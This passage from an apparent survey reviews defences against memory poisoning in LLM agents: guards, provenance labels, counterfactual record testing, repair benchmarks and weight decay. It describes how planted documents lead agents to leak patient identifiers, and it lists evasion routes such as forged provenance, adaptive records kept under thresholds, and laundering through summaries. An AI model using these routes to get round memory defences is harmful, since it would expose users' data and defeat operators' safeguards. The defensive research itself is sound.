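The combination had the highest success on both benchmarks, probably because a detector that reads the text and a guard that tracks its history make different mistakes. The CSQA result is less reliable because the test software set some of MAPLE-Guard's starting information according to which agents were attackers, and that information wouldn't be available in real use.

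PIGuard alone was better than MAPLE-Guard on both measures in one setting. On InjectAgent, where the attack arrives through tools, PIGuard's defence success with Gemma was 60.5%, compared with 33.3% for MAPLE-Guard. With a larger Qwen model on AppWorld, the two defences were almost equal, at 99.4% and 99.8%.

### What a deployed guard would lack

MAPLE-Guard depends heavily on the feedback it receives. After a task, each record that the agents used gets a new usefulness score, which is 80% of the old score plus 0.2 for a success or minus 0.2 for a failure. The record's trust rises by 0.03 after a success and falls by 0.05 after a failure, so it declines over time if fewer than 62.5% of the tasks that use the record succeed. A genuine record about a difficult subject could therefore lose trust simply because those tasks often fail.

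The feedback also affects what the agents remember, because new memories in the full version can include the reference answer as a verified experience. Part of the higher defence success may therefore come from better memories. A deployed agent might learn from a user's correction or a rejected payment, but these signals come late and are often missing.

The guard also depends on accurate records of origin. If an attacker can forge a record's source, writer or parents, the two most heavily weighted signals become misleading.

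Another weakness is that Xiong and colleagues chose the rules' weights, phrases and limits by hand, and they don't claim that these are the best ones. Two of the eight signals look for answers to multiple-choice questions, which are common in benchmarks but rare in ordinary memories. Three patterns for detecting commands to always give a certain answer never match, because they contain capital letters and the software converts the text to lower case.

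Xiong and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, which would be designed to get past this particular guard. They acknowledge that an attacker could write records that stay below the limits at every step. Someone who had read the rules could probably do this easily, because the score uses fixed phrases.

The benefit was also small in larger groups. With 30 agents, the guard reduced retrieval damage from 26.5% to 23.2%, and with 50 agents from 24.3% to 21.8%. But the guard needs no extra model calls, and without an attack it did not lower success by more than 1.5 points on any of the five benchmarks.

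### A label that survives the session

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance more simply. The attacker uploads a document that looks like an ordinary company policy but requires reports to include customer or patient numbers, which the real rules forbid. Three agents share the memory and write reports from it. In 508 checks, a safety classifier trained to recognise memory poisoning flagged none of the documents that passed selection, because they contained nothing that looked hostile.

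When someone uploads a document, the software labels it "external" in its stored metadata. When an agent later retrieves the document, a text filter removes any instruction about which data fields to include. Together, these steps blocked 107 of 110 attacks (97%).

Storing the label with the record makes the control last across sessions. FIDES, an earlier system, reliably tracks the origin of data within a session but keeps its labels in temporary state. It lost the label between sessions in 101 of the 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

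The 97% isn't a general success rate for provenance labels, because the filter was written for this attack and an attacker could phrase the instruction differently. The filter also wouldn't catch a false account number for Northgate, because it contains no instruction. Results by subject were also mixed. The control blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports and 13 of 15 attacks on health records with two of the models. Two other models still included patient identifiers, which they inferred from wording in earlier reports.

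Summaries are a larger problem. If an agent summarises an external document and the software labels the summary as internal, the false policy returns and appears to come from a trusted source. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge this gap. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* closes it in principle by never giving a summary more authority than its sources, but the software must then record which sources each summary used.

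### Finding the record responsible

Repair starts with recognising that the memory is at fault. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that operators may retrain a model when they should quarantine part of its memory. Retraining would leave the poisoned record in place, and the bad behaviour could return the next time an agent retrieved it.

Ahad and colleagues tested whether the cause of a failure can be correctly identified from session logs. They applied three existing methods to 64 failures that a planted document had caused. The first method attributed all 64 to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third gave an ambiguous result for all 64. The paper's abstract mentions only the first method's result.

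They also present a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. The proof holds at most for an auditor who sees only the logs. If the auditor ran the model with an empty memory, a misaligned model would still break the rules and a healthy one normally wouldn't.

Their own test, Counterfactual Composition Testing, uses the same idea on single records:

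1. Run the task several times with the memory as it is, and confirm that most runs break the rule.
2. Sort the records by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the first record and run the task again. If most runs now follow the rule, that record is the cause.
4. Otherwise, put the record back and try the next one.

The test found the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks and raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios without an attack. Ahad and colleagues report a detection rate of 87.5% (21 of 24) because they exclude one case in which the violation did not recur. In the three remaining failures, removing the document did not stop a model from adding health-record identifiers, apparently because of wording that had built up in earlier reports.

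These figures are somewhat optimistic. Ahad and colleagues ran the experiment six times with changes in between and report the sixth run, the first to meet all their criteria. In the first five runs, the test found 76–84% of the planted documents, and two runs had one false alarm each.

The test runs only after an incident, so the computation it needs is less of a problem than it would be for a check that runs at every request. With 91 records and three trials each, the worst case is 276 runs. The search usually ends sooner because a document that affects all three agents is near the top of the list. An agent that makes payments would need a simulated environment for these runs, so that it doesn't pay the same invoice each time.

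The test removes one record at a time, so it can miss forged notes that repeat the same claim. If fragments only work together, it would flag the first one it removed and leave the others in the store.

### Removing a record without losing others

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents could repair their own memories. The researchers ran its 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, the agent first encountered the hostile content during an ordinary task. If the content reached memory, the researchers made two copies of the poisoned memory and tested the attack on one and repair on the other.

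For the repair, the agent received a general request to check its memory for security problems, compare relevant memories with authoritative documents in the workspace, and delete or correct only unsafe memories. The request didn't name the hostile record.

On average, the agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of poisoned cases but kept all the required genuine memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. Agents therefore failed more often by deleting too much than by missing the hostile record, though losing even one required memory counted as a failure.

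The table gives the share of poisoned cases with a complete repair. Each range covers three models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 46–88% | 37–51% |
| Mem0 | 35–86% | 32–62% |
| Mem0 with entity links | 39–87% | 32–55% |
| A-MEM | 88–93% | 21–49% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst results. An agent using A-MEM could delete a note only after searching for it and confirming its exact identifier, which may have prevented careless deletions in OpenClaw. But Hermes had to follow the same procedure and did much worse. Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause, so we can't conclude that A-MEM's design makes repair easier.

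A high repair rate also didn't guarantee strong resistance to attacks. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing the built-in files with A-MEM raised the repair rate from 46.3% to 87.6% but lowered the attack success rate only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

The scores have some measurement error. Each case ran once, and the model that judged most of the results agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of labels.

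Real repairs may be harder for two reasons. The workspace contained documents with the correct rules, while a personal memory often holds the only copy of a fact. The repair also started from a copy of the memory made right after the poisoning, before any later task had used the hostile record. By the time someone notices a real attack, the hostile content may have spread to other records, as it did in *MemoryDojo*.

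### Undoing what the record changed

Deleting a record doesn't reverse its effects on the rest of the memory. What remains depends on the design:

| What the record affected | What deletion can leave behind | What a full repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| The search graph in a vector index | Missing links between genuine records | Rebuilding the index |
| Entity links | Links to a record that no longer exists | Removing them but keeping entities that other records use |
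| Neighbouring notes in A-MEM | Descriptions and tags that a model rewrote because of the record | Restoring the earlier wording and embedding |
| Summaries and later records | The same false content under another origin | Deleting them or writing them again from the remaining sources |
| Older facts in Graphiti | A true fact still marked as expired | Making the fact valid again |

The version of Mem0 with entity links in MemSecBench handles the second row automatically. When an agent deletes a memory, the system removes that memory's identifier from every linked entity, then deletes only the entities that no remaining memory mentions. This cleanup is fairly easy because the links contain no content of their own.

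Rewritten notes are harder to repair. The A-MEM notes in the benchmark include a history of their changes, which could help someone restore an old description. But the agents had no tool for editing notes, so they could correct a note only by deleting it and writing it again. The new note would then go through A-MEM's linking and rewriting steps, which might change other notes. MemSecBench checked that the meaning of genuine memories survived, but not whether their links and search positions were restored.

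Restoring a snapshot avoids many of these problems because it reverses everything at once. Chen and colleagues needed exact copies of each poisoned memory for their tests, and their methods show what a snapshot has to contain. For Mem0 with entity links, they saved the memories, entities, embeddings, links and change history. For OpenClaw's files, they saved only the text and rebuilt the search index from it, which also removes any damage inside the index.

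Restoring a snapshot removes every genuine memory added since. If a hostile email arrived in March and someone notices false payments in June, restoring a February snapshot loses three months of work. The operator also has to know when the attack began.

A more selective method would restore the February snapshot and reprocess the later messages without the hostile email. This should also remove the links, summaries and rewrites that came from the email. The software would have to keep the original messages, as Graphiti does, and leave out later messages that the false memory had influenced. A model might also extract different facts the second time. None of the work described here tests this method.

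Another selective method would trace each record's parents to find everything derived from the hostile record, then remove or rewrite it. MAPLE-Guard stores the information this requires but uses it only to restrict records. The repair would be incomplete wherever provenance is missing, because a summary with no recorded source would look independent and remain in the store.

### Letting suspicious records fade

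A genuine record deleted by mistake may be impossible to recover. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gentler repair than deletion, called DREAM, which lowers a suspicious record's chance of retrieval over repeated rounds. Each record has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the record's similarity to a query by this weight.

To find suspicious records, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding and measures how it responds. It combines three scores: how similar the noisy embedding is to the original, whether it is closer to the original than to the average of all records, and a "coherence" score. A record becomes suspicious if its total is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. It then loses weight according to

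$$w_{\text{new}} = w\, e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + k s)(1 - c)$$

Here $s$ measures how suspicious the record has been in recent rounds, and $c$ measures how useful it has been in successful tasks. The constants $\lambda_0$ and $k$ control how fast the record loses weight. For the health-records agent, these are 0.4 and 10, so a fully suspicious record with no history of use keeps about 1% of its weight after one round.

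DREAM worked well against known attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini on one health-records dataset, it cut AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy from 71% to 85%. It also cut MINJA's success rate from 91% to 1.6%. It was less reliable on general-knowledge questions, where MINJA still succeeded 12% of the time with the same model.

The noise test's success is harder to explain. The coherence score is a fixed, increasing function of the first score, so it can't separate poisoned from genuine records any better than the first score does. Yet Liu and colleagues report that it separates them much more clearly. Different agents also needed different noise strengths, and the strength that worked best for health records was too weak for general questions. An operator might not know which strength to choose without a known attack to test against.

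Genuine records may lose weight too. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 21% of records would fall below the threshold in any round. Under the published rules, a record regains weight only if it passes the noise test and its usefulness is above 0.5. Records retrieved together share the credit for a successful task, so four equally relevant ones would get at most 0.25 each. A record that never looked suspicious but had no history of use would keep only 2% of its weight after ten rounds. In the experiments, genuine records kept nearly all their weight, so the starting values or the code may prevent this loss. A long test with facts that users rarely need, such as an allergy, would show whether those records keep their weight.

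Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who prepares records to pass the noise test. They consider such an attack difficult because the attacker would need detailed knowledge of the defence.

Fading also leaves the record in the store, and the record's weight affects only the similarity search. In a system with link expansion, a search could retrieve a genuine note and then add the faded record linked to it, unless the software also weighted linked records.
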